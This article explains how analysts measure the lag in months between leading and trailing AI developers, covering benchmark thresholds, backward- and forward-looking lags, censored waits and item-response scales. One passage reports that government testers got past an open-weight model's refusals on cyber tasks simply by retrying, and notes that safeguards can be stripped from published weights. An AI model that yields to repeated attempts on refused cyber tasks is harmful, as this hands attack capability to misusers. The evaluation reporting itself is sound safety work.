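# Time-to-match as a measure of the lag between AI developers

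## What a lag in months means

Time-to-match measures how far one AI developer trails another. It is the number of months between the date a leading developer first reached a given score on a test and the date a trailing developer first equalled that score. When a government institute or a research group describes a laboratory or a country's models as four or eight months behind, it has usually made some version of this calculation. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the two dates.

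### Benchmarks, models and the frontier

AI developers release their systems as named models, each with a release date, and evaluators compare these models by running them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. Some benchmarks involve much longer work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. The scores in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) include the average number of steps each model completed.

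Anyone can read the questions of a public benchmark, so they can end up in developers' training data, and a model that has seen them may score higher than its ability warrants. The organisation that runs a held-out, or private, benchmark keeps the questions to itself.

Models also differ in whether their developers publish the weights, or parameters, which are the very large set of numbers that training produces. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and let customers use the model only through the developer's own service. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. As TIME magazine pointed out in November 2024, Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models but not the training data or the training code, both of which the Open Source Initiative's definition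 requires.

Any time-to-match figure has a leader and a follower. Each can be a single developer, such as OpenAI or Meta, or a group, such as all closed models or all Chinese developers. A party's frontier on a given date is the best score any of its models has reached by then. The frontier never falls, and most releases don't raise it. Of the 324 open models on *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an independent tracking page, only 23 beat every earlier open model.

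### Two lines on a chart

A chart of two frontiers, with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, helps show what the months refer to. In this example OpenAI is the leader and Meta is the follower. The scores come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation that ran many models on GPQA Diamond and last updated its published table of results in February 2025. OpenAI's line stands at 43% from 6 November 2023, when GPT-4 Turbo came out, and steps up to 49% on 13 May 2024 with GPT-4o. Meta's line starts at 25%, the expected score from guessing on four-option questions, and steps up to 38% on 18 April 2024 with Llama 3 70B.

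On 30 June 2024 the vertical distance between the lines is 49 minus 38, or 11 percentage points. This is the score gap, the difference between two parties' scores on one date. OpenAI's line first reaches 38% on 6 November 2023 and Meta's on 18 April 2024, 164 days or 5.4 months later. This horizontal distance is the time-to-match.

The two distances can move separately. On the day GPT-4o came out the score gap widened from 5 points to 11, while the 5.4 months at the height of 38% stayed exactly as they were, since both of the dates behind them lay in the past. Then, on 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 51% and so passed both of OpenAI's steps at once. At 43% Meta arrived 8.5 months after OpenAI, and at 49% it arrived 2.3 months after. One release closed two lags of quite different lengths. (The scores carry standard errors of two to four points, so the exact dates on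 which the lines pass a given height are shakier than the arithmetic suggests.)

### The procedure, and one case

In general form the calculation has four steps:

1. Fix a benchmark on which both parties' models have scores.
2. Pick a score on it, the threshold.
3. Find each party's first crossing: the earliest date on which it had a model at or above the threshold.
4. Subtract the leader's date from the follower's.

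If *t*<sub>L</sub>(*s*) is the date the leader first reaches the score *s* and *t*<sub>F</sub>(*s*) is the date the follower does, then the time-to-match at *s* is *t*<sub>F</sub>(*s*) − *t*<sub>L</sub>(*s*). If the follower has not yet reached *s*, it has no date to subtract from, so *s* is an unmatched threshold and the lag there grows by a day every day. Step 3 uses the words "at or above" because a new model rarely scores exactly at a threshold and often passes several at once.

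In one well-known case, OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model, on 12 September 2024. It was an early version of OpenAI's first model built to reason at length before answering, and it was the first model to cross a number of benchmark thresholds. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published R1 with open weights on 20 January 2025, and R1 crossed several of the same thresholds. With closed models as the leader and open-weight models as the follower, the lag is 130 days, or about 4.3 months at an average of 30.4 days per month.

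Step 3 takes more care than the others, because an earlier and weaker model may already have reached o1-preview's level. DeepSeek had released another open-weight model, V3, on 26 December 2024. If V3 had matched o1-preview, the lag would have been about three and a half months. A table that Epoch AI published in October 2025 gives each model a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single measure of capability fitted to many benchmarks. V3 scored 132.3 and o1-preview scored 134.6, so V3 fell just short on that scale.

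R1's several crossings with o1-preview all give a lag of 4.3 months because they use the same two release dates. They are good evidence that R1 matched o1-preview broadly and not just on one lucky test, but they provide only one measurement of the lag. The 4.3 months measure how long after o1-preview's release R1 matched it. R1 had still not caught up with OpenAI when it came out, since OpenAI had released the full o1 on 5 December 2024.

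### Where the figures come from

The current run of such figures began with a report that Epoch AI published in November 2024. According to TIME, Epoch's researchers analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They compared the top open and closed models on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They also looked at the computing power used to train each model, which had historically been a good proxy for capability. Ben Cottier, who led the work, summed up the result as a lag of about one year.

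The report's best-known example was Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B followed on 23 July 2024, 497 days (16.3 months) later. Whether it was the first open model to match GPT-4 depends on the test. In Epoch's GPQA Diamond table, Llama 3 70B had outscored the June 2023 version of GPT-4 three months earlier, by 38% to 33%, though that margin is no larger than the combined error on the two scores. Epoch's results also varied a great deal by subject, so "about one year" summarizes a wide range. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, cites the report for a lag of roughly 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

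Epoch has repeated the exercise several times since. The publications under Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* report lags of between three and seven months on the ECI, on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and, in October 2026, on cyber capability. Independent analysts have also measured the lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* plots, for each record-setting open model, how many months earlier a closed model had reached the same level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research newsletter on chips and AI, ran models itself and divided the history into eras, each with the benchmarks people took seriously at the time.

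Two government bodies also make this comparison. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests leading Chinese models against American ones, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. AISI tested the same model that summer and, in its first public analysis of the question, put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months. Clark (2026), in the widely read newsletter *Import AI 465*, opened with AISI's result under a headline about a shrinking gap. AISI had warned that its tests covered only cyber capability and supported no inference about anything else.

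### Why months and not points

Calling a model "significantly less capable" doesn't specify how much less. A score gap is more exact, but points on one benchmark do not convert into points on another. When Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o1 with Phi-4, at the time the best model with downloadable weights, o1 led by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and by 29 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. Those figures do not establish that Phi-4 was further behind in mathematics than in science, because a point may be much easier to gain on one test than on the other. Points on a composite index are also hard to interpret. In May 2026 Epoch reported that open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months. Readers could understand the four months without explanation, but Epoch had to explain the 8 points by comparing them to the gap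 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

One drawback of measuring lag in months is that the result depends on the leader's pace as well as the follower's. A follower that is a few points short can be many months behind if the leader moves slowly, but may be only weeks behind if the leader moves fast. This is often acceptable for planning, because plans are also made in calendar time.

According to AISI, the lag between closed and open models gives cyber defenders "preparation time". Defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar capabilities become available without the same protections. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off users, improve its safeguards and, if necessary, withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once the weights are public, because people can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor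 them. Epoch's 2024 report had already described the lag as a window for policymakers and AI companies to assess new capabilities.

AISI's testing gives some idea of what happens once an open-weight model catches up with a closed one. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, occasionally refused a cyber task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices.

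The length of the lag also matters for regulation. Elizabeth Seger of Demos, a British think tank, told TIME in 2024 that if the gap between open and closed models kept widening, regulators could worry less about open models, because dangerous capabilities would appear first in closed models, which are easier to regulate. If the gap narrowed, regulators would have to think much harder about open models, which have no central body to regulate.

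Treating a lag as preparation time assumes that the next match will take about as long as the last one. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched had all come out by February 2026. In April, two newer closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI states that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested, was still at the level of the February models, so the lag behind the April models could not yet be measured.

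## Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

AISI measured the lag between GLM-5.2 and closed models that GLM-5.2 had already matched, while the lag behind the April models depends on a match that has not happened yet. People call both "the lag", but they are different quantities.

Write *f*(*d*) for a party's frontier on a date *d*, and *t*(*s*) for its first crossing of a score *s*. With the subscripts L for the leader and F for the follower, the lag at *s* is

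ℓ(*s*) = *t*<sub>F</sub>(*s*) − *t*<sub>L</sub>(*s*).

The lag is positive if the leader reached *s* first and negative if the follower did, in which case the two have swapped roles at that score. If the follower has not reached *s*, the lag is at least the time since *t*<sub>L</sub>(*s*).

Which *s* to use is a separate problem. Because ℓ depends on a score and not on a date, we must decide which date each lag belongs to before we can use ℓ to find "the lag in July 2024".

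### Two dates for one number

DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months. An analyst can plot this lag at September 2024, when o1-preview came out, or at January 2025, when R1 did. Plotting it at September 2024 means that the closed frontier of that month took 4.3 months to match, while plotting it at January 2025 means that the open frontier had by then reached the level of the closed frontier 4.3 months earlier. Both statements are true, and the choice hardly matters for a single pair of models.

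With several lags it can change the apparent trend. These are the three lags between OpenAI and Meta on GPQA Diamond from the earlier example:

| Score | OpenAI's first crossing | Meta's first crossing | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 6 November 2023 | 18 April 2024 | 5.4 |
| 43% | 6 November 2023 | 23 July 2024 | 8.5 |
| 49% | 13 May 2024 | 23 July 2024 | 2.3 |

When the lags are plotted at OpenAI's dates, they average about 7 months for November 2023 (5.4 and 8.5) and fall to 2.3 months for May 2024, so Meta seems to be catching up quickly. The same lags show no trend when plotted at Meta's dates, because the lag for April 2024 is 5.4 months and the two for July, 8.5 and 2.3 months, also average 5.4.

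The two datings correspond to two questions that someone might have on a given day *d*. One is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. This is the backward-looking lag:

*B*(*d*) = *d* − *t*<sub>L</sub>(*f*<sub>F</sub>(*d*)).

The other is how long the follower will take to reach where the leader is now. This is the forward-looking lag:

*W*(*d*) = *t*<sub>F</sub>(*f*<sub>L</sub>(*d*)) − *d*.

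The backward-looking lag starts from the follower's best score and the forward-looking lag starts from the leader's, so the two need not be equal.

A chart that dates lags to the follower's releases can still confuse how far behind the follower is on that date with the age of the gaps its release closed. On 23 July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% and OpenAI's best model 49%, so Meta wasn't behind on this benchmark that day. The 8.5 and 2.3 months are the ages of the gaps that Meta's release closed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* avoids the ambiguity by using only the follower's new top score. An analyst who counts every threshold the model passed will get some longer lags for the same release, because the leader had reached some of those thresholds much earlier.

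### Which lag can be measured today

Analysts can calculate *B*(*d*) on day *d* because they already know the follower's best score and the date the leader first reached that score. *W*(*d*) depends on the date the follower reaches the leader's present score. If the follower is behind, that date is in the future, so analysts have to forecast it on day *d* and fill in the actual date later.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, draws the same distinction and notes that a forward-looking figure depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much new AI systems speed up research. The article's main example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Its preliminary ECI score fell between those of two OpenAI models, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier, looking backward. Looking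 forward, the comparison is with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose ECI score scaling01 had to estimate. K3 was nowhere near it. On the day of K3's release, 100 days after Mythos Preview's, the only observed fact about that lag was that it exceeded 3.3 months. The article's central forecast was 11 months, counted from Mythos Preview's release.

Most published figures are backward-looking, even when their wording doesn't make this clear. AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months because GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short cyber tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on long simulated attacks. Epoch AI's October 2026 cyber study is explicitly backward-looking and places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood 6 to 7 months earlier. A defender who wants to know how soon an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview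 needs the forward-looking lag.

### The lag grows until the follower ships

Because *B*(*d*) contains today's date, it rises by one day every day while the follower's best score stays the same. It falls when the follower releases a model that passes one of the leader's earlier steps, so its plot over time has a sawtooth shape.

The release dates and ECI scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 show one full tooth, with Moonshot as the follower and the closed models together as the leader.

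| Date in 2026 | Moonshot's best model | ECI | First closed model at or above it | Backward-looking lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5, released that day | 148.2 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 5.7 |
| 19 April | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 8.4 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6, released that day | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 5.0 |
| 28 May | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.3 |

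Moonshot's measured lag grew by 2.7 months between January and April, then fell by 3.4 months overnight when it released K2.6. Its actual progress was steadier than this, since it was presumably working on K2.6 for much of that time and benchmarks measure only released models. An estimate of its lag that spring could have been five months or eight, depending on the week.

A new record doesn't always reduce the lag. On 7 April another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.9. If Moonshot and Z.ai are counted together as the follower, this raised the follower's best score by 1.7 points and narrowed the score gap. But the backward-looking lag was still 8.0 months that day and kept growing, because GPT-5, at 150.0, was still the first closed model to score at least 149.9.

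Because of the sawtooth, averages over days also differ from averages over releases. If a model enters with a lag of ℓ and remains the follower's best for a period Δ, the average lag over that period is ℓ + Δ/2. Kimi K2.5 entered with a lag of 5.7 months and Moonshot took 83 days to replace it, so its daily average was about 7 months. Epoch's headline figure of four months for open-weight models is a daily average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by contrast, records each lag on the day of release, when it is smallest.

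The lag varies more over longer periods. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed US models on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

### Unmatched thresholds

Eleven months after OpenAI released o1-preview, open models had still not matched its advance on WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, DeepSeek's R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but did not catch up with OpenAI's o1 models on these tasks. An improved R1 in May 2025 did not catch up either, and the next three Chinese models, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, only roughly matched DeepSeek.

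The article took this as a sign that the gap was not shrinking, since open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on the same benchmark. Using an unfinished wait this way is reasonable, but the inference is weaker than it looks because eleven months is only a minimum. It rules out a repeat of the four-month lag between o1-preview and R1 on other tests, but the final wait could still have been a little shorter than the one for GPT-4.

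A single release by the leader can create both a threshold that a follower has matched and one that it has not. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI. Gemini 3 Pro had been the first model to pass that score, but its own score was higher, at 153.5. So on 20 April 2026, Moonshot's backward-looking lag was 5.0 months, counted from Gemini 3 Pro's release, while the wait for a Moonshot model as good as Gemini 3 Pro had not ended. If scaling01's preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 is right, that wait ended on 16 July, after 7.9 months.

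Leaving out unmatched thresholds distorts any chart that dates lags to the leader's releases, because a threshold that the leader passed *k* months ago can be included only if its lag is *k* months or less. Suppose that, at all times, half of thresholds take 3 months to match and the other half take 12. All the thresholds that the leader passed two years ago have been matched, and their average lag is 7.5 months. Of those it passed six months ago, only the quick half have been matched, so the recorded average is 3 months. The chart shows the lag falling by more than half, although the true average has not changed.

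The omission can affect a single average too. In an October 2025 study, Epoch AI measured the horizontal distance between the closed and open lines over the range of ECI scores that both had reached, and found an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). Excluding the scores that only closed models had reached pulls the average down, because the newest scores could be included only if open models had matched them quickly.

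Epoch noted that missing benchmark results could have the opposite effect. Some of the latest open models did not have enough results for an ECI score, so a threshold could look unmatched only because nobody had finished testing the model that matched it. Epoch expected gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to improve on the May 2025 version of R1, but in the May 2026 table it scored 140.8, below R1's 142.2. Alibaba's July 2025 version of Qwen3 scored 145.8, so by Epoch's later scores an open model had passed R1 before the October study came out.

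### Does dating by the follower's release remove the bias?

Dating each lag to the follower's release allows a fair comparison between months. The entry for January 2025 contains only the gaps that closed that month. It omits gaps that were still open then, just as the current month's entry omits gaps that are open now. Past entries also stay the same unless the scores change. If each lag is dated to the leader's release instead, the recent end of the chart drifts upward for years as the slow matches come in.

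This removes the false decline at the end of the chart, but a follower adds no entries while it matches no new thresholds. Suppose the leader passes a new threshold on the first of every month. The follower needs 4 months to match each threshold up to and including December's, and 12 months for every threshold from January on. It matches the December threshold in April and then matches nothing until the following January. For those nine months, the latest entry on the chart is 4 months, even though the follower keeps falling further behind. The daily value of *B*(*d*), however, climbs from 4 months in April to 13 by the end of December.

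The same caution applies to AISI's cyber results. AISI described its lag of 4 to 7 months as narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in internal evaluations of earlier open-weight models. Both ranges are backward-looking, so the narrowing reflects only gaps that open-weight models had closed by June 2026. The gap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 opened in April was still open, so it could not affect either range. The backward-looking lag could therefore shrink that summer while the forward-looking lag grew.

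### Counting unfinished waits

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends before every patient has relapsed. They may know only that a patient stayed well for at least 11 months, for example. Statisticians call such a waiting time censored, and they normally keep it in the data as a minimum. Dropping it, or treating the wait as if it ended on the last day of observation, biases the estimate downward.

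The usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which would apply here to waits that start when the leader passes a threshold and end when the follower does. For each wait length *u* at which a match occurred, let *n*<sub>u</sub> be the number of thresholds with a wait of at least *u*, finished or not, and *m*<sub>u</sub> the number that the follower matched after a wait of exactly *u*. The estimated share of thresholds still unmatched after a wait of *u* is the product of (1 − *m*<sub>v</sub>/*n*<sub>v</sub>) over all wait lengths *v* up to and including *u* at which a match occurred. An unfinished wait counts in *n*<sub>u</sub> only for values of *u* up to its length so far.

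For example, a follower might have matched three of six thresholds, after 3, 5 and 9 months, with the other three still unmatched after 4, 7 and 11 months.

1. At 3 months all six were waiting and the follower matched one, which leaves 5/6, or 83%, unmatched.
2. At 5 months the threshold with only 4 months of history has left the calculation. Of the remaining four the follower matched one, which leaves 83% × 3/4, or 63%.
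3. At 9 months two thresholds remain and the follower matched one, which leaves 63% × 1/2, or 31%.

The share first drops below half at 9 months, so the estimated median lag is 9 months. The median of the three finished lags alone is 5 months.

This would let analysts date lags to the leader's releases, which is what matters for preparation time, without the false decline. It would also let them use thresholds that have not yet been matched as evidence. An unmatched threshold would change the estimate a good deal if it were eleven months old, but hardly at all if it were two weeks old.

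The method makes two assumptions that AI data fit poorly. It assumes that the waits are independent, but R1's several matches with o1-preview were not. The effective sample size is the number of distinct pairs of releases, which is small. The method also assumes that a wait still running has the same chance of ending in any later period as other waits that lasted as long. If the jumps of April 2026 are harder to reproduce than earlier ones, that assumption fails for the thresholds people most want to know about.

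### Single developers and groups

A group reaches a score when its first member does, so *t*<sub>G</sub>(*s*) is the minimum of the members' *t*<sub>i</sub>(*s*). Adding a member to a group can make its first crossing earlier but never later. Adding followers therefore shortens the lag or leaves it unchanged, and adding leaders lengthens it or leaves it unchanged.

In Epoch's May 2026 table, closed models first passed an ECI of 149 with GPT-5. Moonshot alone followed 8.4 months later, with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot and Z.ai together needed only 8.0 months, thanks to GLM-5.1. With Alibaba in the group the lag is at most 7.8 months, because its Qwen 3.6 Plus had scored 149.1 on 31 March. (Qwen 3.6 Plus is a closed model, so it counts for a group of Chinese developers and not for a group of open-weight ones.)

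Changing which developer counts as the leader has a larger effect. On its release day, Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind the closed models as a group, which here means behind Google. It was 4.3 months behind OpenAI, which first passed 151.6 with GPT-5.2, and 2.4 months behind Anthropic, which first passed that score with Opus 4.6 in February.

Two estimates of the time taken to match GPT-4 differ, probably in part because they track different followers. TIME reported that Meta took 16 months. Epoch's October 2025 analysis found that open models as a group took about 14 months, because DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 before Llama 3.1 405B did. The methods also differ, since Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2 as a match even though its ECI was 125 and GPT-4's was 126.

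A group's lag can also shrink when none of its members has become faster. If several new companies start releasing open-weight models, the chance rises that at least one will match the leader early. The group's lag is the right measure for someone worried about what anyone can download, because it makes no difference which company published the weights. It is a poor guide to whether Moonshot or any other particular company is gaining on OpenAI.

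The minimum rule also applies to forecasts, and separate trend lines for a group and its members can violate it. scaling01's line for all Chinese models reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score 11 months after Mythos Preview's release, while the lines for Moonshot and Z.ai each reach it in under nine months. These central forecasts cannot all be right, because Chinese models as a group will have matched Mythos Preview as soon as either company does.

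## The benchmarks used, singly and combined

A time-to-match calculation needs release dates, which are public, and scores from running both parties' models on the same tests. Analysts have used single benchmarks, averages of several benchmarks, and scales that a statistical model fits to dozens of benchmarks. Results can differ even on the same fitted scale. For example, Epoch AI has published average lags of three, four and seven months, all measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

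### Single tests

The simplest choice is one benchmark with results for both parties. A common one is GPQA Diamond, a set of biology, chemistry and physics questions written by PhD-level experts. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. FrontierMath is a harder set of mathematics problems, which Epoch AI keeps private. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests abstract reasoning. CAISI uses its semi-private tasks, which a limited number of outside parties may have seen.

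METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports a time horizon instead of a percentage. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The threshold for a match is then a task length, such as one hour.

A single test is easy to explain, and one evaluator can run every model on it in the same way. But the lag measured on one test may differ from the lag on another, even in the same subject. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of advanced high-school competition problems, and 19% on FrontierMath. A follower could match the first score and still be far below the second. Epoch also finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which limits how long two developers can be compared on the same test.

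It also matters who ran the models, because developers choose which of their own results to publish. DeepSeek's reported results put V4-Pro level with US models about two months old, while CAISI's own tests put it about eight months behind. Most of the measures behind published lags use independent runs:

| Measure | Form of the score | Who runs the tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Percentage correct | Epoch AI and CAISI, separately; developers also report their own scores |
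| FrontierMath | Percentage correct | Epoch AI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Percentage correct | ARC Prize Foundation; CAISI also runs the semi-private tasks |
| METR time horizon | Length of task | METR |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 0 to 100 | Artificial Analysis, with estimates for some models |
| ECI | Points, with no maximum | Epoch AI, other evaluators and, for some older benchmarks, developers |
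| CAISI's scale | Points, with no maximum | CAISI |

Scores on older tests are harder to compare. Most available scores for MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, come from developers' own reports, and developers did not all give their models the same number of worked examples.

### Weighted averages

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. If a model scores *s*<sub>b</sub> out of 100 on benchmark *b*, which has weight *w*<sub>b</sub>, the index is the sum of *w*<sub>b</sub>*s*<sub>b</sub> over all the benchmarks. The weights add up to 1, so the index also runs from 0 to 100.

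Anyone can check a weighted average of benchmark scores by hand, but the choice of weights can decide whether a follower has caught up. Suppose the leader scores 80 on coding and 40 on science, and the follower scores 60 and 58. With equal weights, the leader averages 60 and the follower 59, so the follower has not caught up. If science gets 60% of the weight, the leader averages 56 and the follower 58.8, so the follower is ahead.

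An average also requires a score on every test. If a model has no science result, the analyst must leave the model out or estimate the missing score. A rise from 20% to 25% on one test adds as much to the average as a rise from 90% to 95% on an equally weighted test, although the second rise halves the model's errors.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) estimates how hard each test is from the results themselves, so it can handle missing scores. It comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had taken different exams. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions:

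1. Record which tasks each model solved. Not every model needs to have tried every task.
2. Assume that each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, both on the same scale.
3. Assume that model *i* solves task *j* with probability σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. One unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and two units higher, 88%.
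4. Find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results.
5. Convert the abilities to a convenient scale.

Only the difference between θ and δ affects the probabilities, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing. The zero point of the scale is therefore arbitrary.

Two models that never took the same test can be compared through a third model that took both. For example, suppose all the tasks within a test are equally hard. An old model took only test A and solved 50%, and a new model took only test B and also solved 50%. A third model took both, and solved 88% of A and 27% of B. Its ability is then 2 units above A's difficulty and 1 unit below B's, so B is 3 units harder than A. A model that solves 50% of a test has an ability equal to the test's difficulty, so the new model is 3 units more able than the old one.

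The comparison depends on how accurately the tests are linked. If a technical fault had lowered the third model's score on B to 27% when it should have been 50%, then B would be only 2 units harder than A and the new model's lead would shrink by a third. One bad run matters less when many models have taken both tests. CAISI keeps older benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro in its fit, which helps connect the latest models with earlier ones.

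### CAISI's scale

CAISI's version is called the one-parameter logistic model because difficulty is each task's only parameter. CAISI says it chose this version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. This version also makes differences in ability easy to interpret. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and here they equal e<sup>θ − δ</sup>. When two AI models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which is e<sup>θ₁ − θ₂</sup> for every task.

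CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in odds. In its May 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The difference is 460 points, and 10<sup>460/400</sup> is about 14, so on any given task GPT-5.5's odds of success are about fourteen times V4-Pro's. What this means in percentages depends on the task:

| V4-Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
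|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The two models' scores on whole benchmarks are closer than a factor of fourteen suggests. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, V4-Pro scored an estimated 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, about a fivefold difference in odds. (CAISI ran V4-Pro on some of the challenges and used IRT to estimate its score on the full set.) A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this effect. If V4-Pro had a 99% chance on a third of a benchmark's tasks, 50% on another third and 1% on the rest, it would average 50%. With fourteen times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would have chances of 99.9%, 93% and 12%, and would average 69%. Those averages differ by a factor of only about two in odds.

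### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the method behind the ECI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind funded the paper and some DeepMind researchers helped write it, but the index is Epoch's own product. It now combines 41 benchmarks.

Where CAISI models individual tasks, Epoch models a benchmark's overall score. It also gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

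σ(α<sub>b</sub>[*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>]),

where *C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability (its ECI), *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty and α<sub>b</sub> is its slope. A steep slope means that a few ECI points make a big difference to the score. Epoch illustrates this with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, an earlier relative of ARC-AGI-2. Both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
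|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The slopes explain why the same gap in capability can look small on one test and large on another. Two models 8 ECI points apart, one on each side of 145.4, would differ by about 16 percentage points on WeirdML and 40 on ARC-AGI. The slopes also affect how long a benchmark remains useful. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the best models would take two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about eleven months on ARC-AGI.

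Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, along with a noise level for each benchmark. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity, and a model's published ECI is the average of its range. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not a model's release date, its developer or the computing power behind it. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because a score close to either end gives little information about how capable the model is.

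The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to these two. When Epoch launched the index, it noted that 5 ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held in May 2026, the 8-point average gap between open-weight and closed models amounted to about a threefold difference in task length.

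Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself and collects other scores from independent leaderboards and the organisations that created the tests. For a set of older benchmarks, it relies on developers' model cards and technical reports. Epoch acknowledges that developers may have picked these scores to flatter their models, but argues that the independent results reduce this bias because they are published whatever the outcome.

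### Three lags from one index

Epoch has calculated average lags on the ECI in three studies, with a different method each time:

| | Open-weight models, October 2025 | Open-weight models, May 2026 | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Closed models | Closed models | US models |
| Period | January 2023 to October 2025 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | 2023 to at least December 2025 |
| What counts as a match | No statistically significant difference in ECI | Follower ahead in at least 5% of resampled fits | Follower no more than 1 ECI point behind |
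| Average taken over | ECI scores | Days | Days |
| Average lag | 3.5 months, published as 3 | 4 months | 7 months, range 4 to 14 |

The October 2025 study measured both the time lag between the closed and open-weight frontiers and the gap in their scores. The score gap averaged 7 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 14.

To calculate the daily average in its May 2026 study, Epoch had to decide when a closed model was significantly better than the best open-weight one. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores with replacement and refitted the index to each sample. If the open-weight model scored higher than an older closed model in at least 5% of these fits, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up.

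Epoch described the four-month gap as slightly larger than the earlier one. This is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the four-month figure is an average over days and so includes the lag's growth between releases, which the October average left out. Four months is also well inside the October study's confidence interval.

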